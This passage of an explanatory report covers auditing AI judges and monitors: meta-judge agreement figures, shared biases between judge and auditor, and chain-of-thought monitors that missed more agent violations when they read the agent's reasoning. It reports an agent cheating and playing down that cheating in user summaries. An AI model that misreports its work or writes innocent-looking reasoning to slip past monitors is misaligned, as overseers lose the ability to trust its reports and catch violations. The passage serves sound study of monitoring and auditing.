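If people reject 100 explanations, the judge rejects 80 of those, and its reasons agree with theirs for 72, the score is 72%. A wrong reason does harm in this system because the model that wrote the explanation receives the judge's reason as an instruction for its next draft. For example, if an explanation wrongly calls a film a comedy and the judge rejects it for being too vague, the next draft may add detail but still call the film a comedy.

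To correct a judge, another model reads the cases where the judge's verdict or reason differed from the person's and revises the judge's written rules. Kong and colleagues compared this with a version that used only the differences in verdicts. They tested three judges, each applying one rule, and repeated the comparison eight times for each. Including the reasons made two of the judges better at rejecting bad explanations, though one of these two also rejected more good ones. It made no difference for the third judge, whose rule already worked well as originally worded. The eight repetitions reshuffled the same test set, so they are weaker evidence than eight separate sets would be.

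Trained raters checked 300 of the meta-judge's comparisons and agreed with 98.6% of them. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how often the reasons really differed. If they had differed in only 3% of the pairs, a meta-judge that always reported agreement would have scored 97%. The figure also covers only comparisons of a judge's reason with a human one. Without a human reason, a meta-judge has to find the fault itself, which is much harder, as DeCert's incomplete lists of issues showed.

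### When the auditor shares the judge's errors

A meta-judge is most likely to miss an error if it would have made the same one. Suppose a judge gives 100 wrong verdicts, half of them because of a misunderstanding that the meta-judge shares. If the meta-judge normally catches 80% of wrong verdicts, it will catch 40 of the other 50 and none of the 50 that come from the shared misunderstanding. It therefore catches 40% overall and misses 60 wrong verdicts, like the reader in the first row of the table.

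Testing the meta-judge on planted errors might not reveal this. If the planted errors were all of kinds it can usually detect, it would catch 80% of them and seem twice as good as it is. The test should therefore also include errors that people have found in the judge's own verdicts, although these leave out errors that people overlook too.

Silva and colleagues list shared biases as an unsolved problem in meta-judging. The risk is greatest when the judge and meta-judge come from the same model family, since they have probably had similar training and may favour similar text. The UK institute also warns of correlated failures, according to Exame. Choosing a meta-judge from another developer should reduce the risk but can't remove it. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed with one another more than with human annotators.

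Auditors can't always choose which models they use to process an agent's reasoning. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process its agents' full reasoning. The institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

Research on monitors, which are AI judges that watch agents, also provides evidence about how written reasons affect an auditing model. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a monitor that detects worrying behaviour can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that developers now commonly use language models as monitors, which may read an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. The chain of thought is like a rationale, because the monitor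 has to decide how much to trust another model's account of its own actions.

Exame reports that in a simulation by the institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only the record of actions, but 51% when it also read the full reasoning. The figures come from an OpenAI system card, presumably *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which appeared a week before Exame's article. According to Exame, the card omits the number of records compared and the reason the monitor did worse with the reasoning. The simulation involved no real systems, and the monitor and the agent came from the same family.

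The miss rates alone don't show whether the monitor became worse at recognising violations or just more lenient. If its false alarms also fell sharply, the reasoning may mainly have made it more trusting, as explanations did in Cai and colleagues' experiment with image questions. In either case, the monitor missed more of the agent's violations.

Other studies have found that monitors do better when they can see the reasoning. Exame mentions tests published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which the reasoning helped monitors find problems they had missed when they saw only the actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought works far better than monitoring only actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. The news site Forkast describes a similar result from the UK institute for an earlier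 model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often omitted or played down its cheating in summaries for users, but called it cheating in its chain of thought.

These results are compatible if the effect depends on what the agent writes. An admission of cheating gives a monitor strong evidence that it couldn't get from an ambiguous action, while an innocent explanation may lead it to dismiss an action it would otherwise have flagged. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. We can't tell from these results which effect will dominate for a new model, and Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

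The GPT-5.6 Sol result is a reason for auditors to compare a judge's rationale with its longer working text when they have access to both. The rationale, like the model's summaries, is written for a reader and may leave out something that appears in the working text.

A monitor can also use the reasoning without letting it excuse a suspicious action. It first judges the actions alone, then reads the reasoning and can add flags but not remove them. On the institute's figures, this rule would have missed at most 19% of the violations, because every violation flagged from the actions would have stayed flagged, and the monitor might have flagged others after reading the reasoning. The rule also produces more false alarms, since the monitor keeps the mistaken flags from both readings. The same rule works for a second reader who judges a case before seeing the rationale, provided that someone else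 then resolves the flags.

### Errors in the text and errors outside it

An auditor can compare a rationale with the case and establish that the judge cited a false fact, gave a reason that shouldn't count or reached a verdict that contradicts its own findings. With access to the files or sources, the auditor can also catch invented evidence. For each of these errors, the auditor can point to the wrong sentence and someone else can confirm it.

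Reading a judge's rationales can't establish that the stated reasons decided its verdicts. Suppose an auditor reads 300 rationales by a judge that favours whichever response comes first. Most of the pairs are close, so the judge can always find a real merit in the response it favours, and every rationale passes. The auditor then swaps the order of the responses and runs the judge again. The verdict changes in 120 cases, compared with 15 when the judge is rerun on the original prompts. Swapping the order therefore adds 105 changed verdicts, or 35% of the sample, and the auditor can measure this without knowing which response in each pair is better.

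Auditors can test the effects of author labels and length in the same way. They can also correct a fault the judge stated, such as the missing dose in the earlier example, to see whether it affected the verdict. These tests reveal only the influences that someone thought to vary, and they miss errors that stay the same when the input changes. For example, a judge that misunderstands a rule may give the same wrong verdict in either order, and the misunderstanding may be visible only in its rationale.
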